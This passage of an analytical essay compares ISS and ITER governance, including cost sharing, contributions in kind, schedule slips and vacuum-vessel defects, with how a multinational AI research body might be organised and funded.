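The current plan, which Russia and the United States drew up in July 2026, is to stop using the ISS at the end of 2030 (郝, *俄美制定联合计划 国际空间站运行拟于2030年底结束*, 2026). But in October, Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said that the partners were discussing operation until 2032 (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题*, 2026). The head of the Russian space agency, however, said that working until 2030 implied bringing the station down in 2031 or 2032 (РИА Новости, *Баканов прокомментировал просьбу США о продлении работы МКС*, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether Russia is considering two more years of research or mainly a slow descent.

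A NASA spokesman said in November that the agency sees no difficulty in operating the station after 2030, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА заявило об отсутствии трудностей для эксплуатации МКС после 2030 года* (2026). In March, a US Senate committee had approved a bill to extend operations to 2032 (*Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base*, 2026). The senators want commercial stations to be ready before operations end, and the companies hoping to build them complain of uncertain schedules and budgets (Aviation Week, *Concerns Loom Amid Space Station Successor Program Delay*). The station's age may limit any extension. A Russian module has leaked air since 2019, and astronauts briefly took shelter in June when the leaks worsened (Turner, *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks*, 2026).

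### Could an AI body borrow these arrangements?

With no detailed proposal to go by, applying these rules to AI is a matter of inference.

ESA's optional programmes look like a useful model for an AI body. All members could fund safety research, while those that wanted shared compute or a frontier model paid for it separately. Safety research belongs in the mandatory part because its published results would help everyone, so governments would be tempted to let others pay. The voting rule would need to change. A state that stays out of an ESA rocket programme has little reason to want a vote on it, but a state that stayed out of a frontier-model programme could still suffer if the model were dangerous. The full council should therefore probably keep control over safety limits. The right to leave after a 20% cost overrun would also cause trouble, because keeping up in AI can mean buying several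 times as much compute.

Geographic return fits AI badly. Suppose a body of European states spent 60% of its money on American chips and divided the other 40% among its members in proportion to their payments. ESA's formula counts only contracts placed in member states, so every member would have a perfect return of 1, even though each would get back only 40 cents of work for every euro it paid. If the United States joined, paid 25% of the budget and won 60% of the contracts, its return would be 2.4 and the other members' average would fall to 0.53, far below ESA's original floor.

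The ESA Convention lets the original participants in an optional programme unanimously exclude that programme from the calculation of industrial return. They could then reward contributions with a share of use, as the ISS does. A state that paid 10% would get 10% of the computing time, wherever the chips came from. This would do less for domestic industry, but it would give researchers and start-ups in every member state access to computing time.

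A lead partner could make an AI body faster by deciding when the others disagreed. The United States would be the obvious candidate, given its share of the world's compute. The others would then depend on its budget votes, its export rules and its willingness to continue, as Europe depended on the shuttle. ISS partners also need American agreement to add new capabilities to the station. Russia had some protection because NASA needed its engines and capsules. In AI, the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but withholding either would disrupt the whole industry, so neither country could practically use them as leverage in a dispute over a research programme.

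The ISS rules on secrecy are more promising for cooperation between rivals. Partners normally share the data needed to connect their modules safely, but they can restrict detailed designs, and none has to break its own export laws. Rival governments could similarly agree on common safety tests and run them on their own models without handing the models over. They could not train one model together on those terms, because any partner with access to the model's weights could copy them and leave, whereas a station module stays under its owner's control.

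## Why has ITER run late and over budget, and would an AI body do the same?

NASA can usually decide when the ISS partners disagree, but ITER has no lead partner. Its seven members are building a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a plasma. This gas is so hot that the atomic nuclei in it fuse and release energy. The members want the machine to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Construction began in 2010, and the machine has not yet held any plasma.

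### How the members divide the work

The ITER members' 2006 agreement took effect in October 2007. Europe, as host, pays 45.6% of the construction cost and the other six pay 9.1% each, mostly in kind, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The ITER Organization, the central body at the site in southern France, is responsible for the reactor's overall design, assembles it and will run it, but buys few of the main parts. Each member's "domestic agency" orders that member's parts, usually from companies at home, and delivers them. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, is in Barcelona and had 442 staff at the end of 2024, according to the *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) by the European Court of Auditors.

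The members divided the parts according to what each could make and what each wanted to learn to make. Fusion might one day be a large industry, so several members wanted experience with the hardest components. Europe made ten of the large D-shaped magnet coils, for example, and Japan made nine, including a spare. Each member is credited with a fixed value for each part it makes, whatever the part really costs. If the ITER Organization changes a design, the member making that part may have to pay the extra cost, so its agency has a reason to resist.

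ITER's council meets twice a year. It must vote unanimously to appoint the director-general or change the overall budget. On most other matters, members must try for consensus before holding a weighted vote, and in practice they nearly always do. The director-general can't give orders to a factory in Italy or South Korea, because the factory's contract is with the domestic agency.

### What happened to the vacuum vessel

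The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the plasma, consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors, each over 14 metres high and weighing 440 tonnes. The members originally assigned seven sectors to Europe and two to South Korea. In 2016, with Europe behind schedule, they moved two of Europe's sectors to South Korea.

South Korea delivered its four sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel between 2020 and November 2024. Europe delivered its five in the past two years. The last arrived this autumn, 16 years after manufacturing began, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Each sector needs more than 1.6 kilometres of welding, with tolerances of a few millimetres.

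The edges of the first three Korean sectors were slightly out of shape, so the automatic tools for welding them to their neighbours would not have worked properly. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let the final assembly of the vessel begin, partly for this reason. Engineers also discovered that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, the panels that separate the vessel from the very cold magnets. The ITER Organization had already lowered one complete module into the reactor pit in May 2022, and had to lift it out the following year. Workers rebuilt the sectors' edges with new metal, machined them back to shape and replaced many kilometres of pipe. Modules began going into the pit again in April 2025.

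Any manufacturer might have made these mistakes, because welding distorts steel and nobody had built such a vessel before. But contributions in kind lengthened the delays. A module combines a sector from Europe or South Korea with two coils from Europe or Japan and a set of thermal shields, and it can't go into the pit until every part has arrived and fits. Two groups of factories also had to learn the same difficult job. Fusion for Energy's director, Marc Lachaise, says Europe built on lessons from South Korea, which suggests the later sectors benefited. A single supplier would probably have learned those lessons sooner.

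### Three baselines

ITER's schedule slipped before the members had an official baseline. The original target for first plasma, the machine's first brief test, was 2018, according to World Nuclear News. The baseline that the council approved in 2010 put it in late 2019.

| Baseline | First operation | Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the main goal | Europe's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | €6.6 billion up to 2020, in 2008 prices |
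| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | €18.2 billion up to 2035, in 2017 prices |
| 2024 | 2035 | 2039 | €25.8 billion to meet all its obligations, in 2024 prices |

The costs in the table cover different periods and use different price years, so they can't be subtracted from one another. The European Court of Auditors gives a better comparison. In 2024 prices, Fusion for Energy's estimate rose from €21.6 billion at the end of 2023 to €25.8 billion a year later, an increase of €4.2 billion that it attributes mainly to the new baseline.

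No one has a reliable total for all seven members, because each part is counted at a fixed value, whatever the member spends on it. The ITER Organization used to put the total at around €20 billion, and in 2024 its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, announced about €5 billion more. The US Department of Energy estimated $65 billion in 2018, which the ITER Organization rejected. If the other members' costs were in proportion to Europe's, the total would now be about €57 billion. This estimate is crude, because Europe's figure includes costs that the others may not have, but it makes the lower official figures hard to accept as the full cost.

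The ten-year delay in first operation, however, overstates how far the latest plan sets the project back. Under the 2016 plan, engineers would have tested an incomplete machine in 2025 and then spent years adding to it. The 2024 plan skips that test and starts with a more complete reactor. Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that a power plant would burn, is due to start only four years later than previously planned.

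The council endorsed the 2024 baseline as a working plan but has never formally approved it, and the endorsement did not commit the members to the overall cost. The plan extends ITER's operation from 2042, when the founding agreement expires, to 2059. The council may extend the agreement by ten years, which would still leave it seven years short. The French decree authorising the reactor requires it to be running by April 2037, unless France grants an extension.

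### Governance or engineering?

Some of the delay came directly from how the members share control. They were deadlocked for about eighteen months over whether to build in France or Japan. Europe got its site accepted in 2005 by promising Japan extra contracts and staff posts, support for a Japanese director-general and money for fusion research in Japan. The members then signed the agreement before the design was complete, and their agencies later argued with the central organisation over who should pay for changes.

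In 2013 an outside team led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reviewed ITER's management. The team criticised slow decisions, a top-heavy management and poor cooperation between the central organisation and the agencies, and urged the council to bring in a new director-general sooner than planned. Bernard Bigot took over in March 2015. The members gave him more authority over technical decisions and a reserve fund to pay for design changes. The heads of the agencies joined an executive board, and staff from both sides formed joint teams for the vessel and the buildings. The project ran better for several years, but the reforms did not prevent the faults in the first Korean sectors, perhaps because they came too late.

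Other fusion machines show that governance can't fully explain delays and overruns. Germany managed the Wendelstein 7-X reactor largely by itself, yet it started up in 2015, nearly a decade late. The Joint European Torus in Britain, which several European countries built with a common budget and one central buyer, took about five years and came in close to its planned cost. But it was smaller and simpler than ITER and had no superconducting magnets.

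ITER's engineers have also changed important parts of the design. Under the 2024 plan, they will line the vessel with tungsten instead of beryllium, which is toxic. That requires more heating, including 48 additional gyrotrons, the devices that heat the plasma with microwaves. The regulator has caused delays. But it recently agreed to exempt the vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which the council expects to save time and money, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026).

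Supply problems caused by the pandemic and the war in Ukraine explain only a small part of the €4.2 billion cost increase. Fusion for Energy puts their effect at €246 million in 2008 prices, and even double that, to allow for inflation, would still be small by comparison. Governance was probably the larger problem in the early years, when engineers had little to assemble, and engineering has been the larger one since about 2021. Nobody has worked out precisely how much of the delay each caused.

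### Ahead of schedule and short of cash

Since 2024, assembly has gone well. The sixth of the nine modules went into the pit in July, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November, and the last two should be in place by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). The ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council* (2025) reported that the project's schedule and cost indices had been above 1.0 for two years, meaning it had done more work than planned for the time and money spent. However, the indices measure progress against a schedule that already allows for the earlier delays, and the modules still have to be welded together, which is a difficult job.

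Even so, money has become a problem. In a protest letter, Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), three unions representing EU staff say that several members expect to pay less cash between 2026 and 2028, leaving the central organisation short of about €170 million a year, or 20% of its income. In June the council told Barabaschi to cut staff, and he estimated that 6–8% of posts would have to go. Managers also postponed work on about twenty systems. The unions are a party to the dispute, but they give a detailed chronology of internal messages and decisions. The official press release after the June meeting praised the project's execution and did not mention a shortfall.

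Contributions in kind may have made such a shortfall more likely. A government that pays for parts supports its own factories, whereas its cash contributions go to an office in France and are easier to cut. Europe has offered to supply up to 16 of the new gyrotrons if it can pay correspondingly less cash. This would help European industry but leave the central organisation with less cash to pay its engineers.

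### Why the members have stayed

Russia is still a member, despite EU sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine, and its representatives attended the June council meeting, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council* (2026). Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) describes a dilemma for the EU, which still relies on Russian expertise and technology for a project it considers strategic. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said this week that the project would be impossible without Russia, which makes components that no other country produces, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). He was speaking to a Russian news agency at a congress in St Petersburg, which gave him good reason to be diplomatic. Still, splitting the work has made it hard for any member to push out another.

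China is also a member of ITER, although American law largely keeps NASA from working with China. The restriction does not apply to the US Department of Energy, which pays for the American part of ITER. Cooperation is probably easier because fusion power is decades from the market and a tokamak has little immediate military value.

*Science Mega-Project Communities* (Robinson, 2019) examines why CERN, ITER and the ISS hold together when much international cooperation stalls. After more than seventy interviews, Robinson drew two main lessons. First, scientists should have a project ready for when the interests of the major powers shift, because such moments are rare. ITER fits this well, since it grew out of a 1985 meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev. Second, funding should let governments commit, leave the central organisation able to work, and maintain support in each member country.

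This explains why contributions in kind survive despite the trouble they cause. Robinson's evidence is better on why members stay than on how to finish a project on time. But he picked three projects that had lasted, so it is hard to know whether projects that collapsed had the same features. ELDO, the failed European rocket organisation, also spent each government's money at home. Robinson finished his thesis before engineers found the defects in the vessel, and the recent cash shortfall makes his favourable view of the funding system less convincing for ITER.

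### Would an AI body be late too?

An AI body would have far fewer engineering problems than ITER. A data centre consists mostly of standard chips, cables and cooling equipment, and companies usually build a large one in a year or two. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up its first big cluster in 122 days inside an existing factory in Memphis. Public bodies are slower, but not nearly as slow as ITER. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, chose Jülich, Germany, as the site for its JUPITER supercomputer in June 2022 and opened the machine in September 2025.

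Contributions in kind would also cause fewer problems for an AI body. A tokamak missing one of its nine sectors is useless, but if one of nine members delivered its chips late, the other eight could still start work. This holds as long as members contribute whole data centres, or time on them. If each insisted on supplying its own kind of chip for a single cluster, or on writing one part of the training software, the AI body would have ITER's problem of making parts from different members fit together.

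An AI body would still face fights over sites. In 2025 the European Commission invited expressions of interest in hosting the four or five AI gigafactories it had planned, and received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. Money might also arrive slowly. Science|Business reported that by the end of 2024, EuroHPC's private partners had contributed 0.3% of the €900 million expected from them for 2021–27, although the auditors partly blamed the late start of the funding programmes.

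An AI body could tolerate much less delay than ITER. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint* of November 2025 projects that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading training run from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. If governments approved a $3 billion cluster in 2025 and opened it three years later, it would have cost about a seventh as much as the leading cluster. The leading cluster in 2028 would still cost less than Europe expects to spend on ITER, but Europe can spread its ITER spending over decades, and the cluster would soon need replacing. The projections may well be too low. A footnote cites one forecast of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

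The *Blueprint* has 29 authors, including Hoos, who has argued elsewhere for a single visible site. It proposes a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, so that talented people work together. Member states would oversee the partnership, but its appointed leaders would have "operational autonomy". The *Blueprint* lists ITER among its precedents and warns that all of them would need significant changes to be fast enough. It also calls for members to contribute in kind, but doesn't explain how to prevent the disputes this has caused at ITER. The trouble would start with the voting rules and the choice of sites, which it leaves to the founding governments.

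The Centre for Future Generations bases part of its design for a European AI laboratory on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. DARPA gives its programme managers a budget and a few years, and lets them start and drop projects without committee approval. With similar freedom, programme directors at the laboratory could respond to new results much faster than ITER's council can. The arrangement has worked well in the United States, but there the managers answer to one government with one budget. It has not been tested in a body funded by twenty governments, and those governments would still have to agree on which country hosts the data centre.

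Both designs would probably make an AI body faster, but the ISS and ITER offer little evidence that governments would adopt them. ISS partners accepted American leadership because the United States paid for most of the station, and no member of a partnership of mid-sized states would be in that position. ITER's members did give their director-general more power, but only after a damning review and more than seven years under the original arrangement. AI can change a great deal in that time, given that OpenAI's best language model seven years ago was GPT-2.
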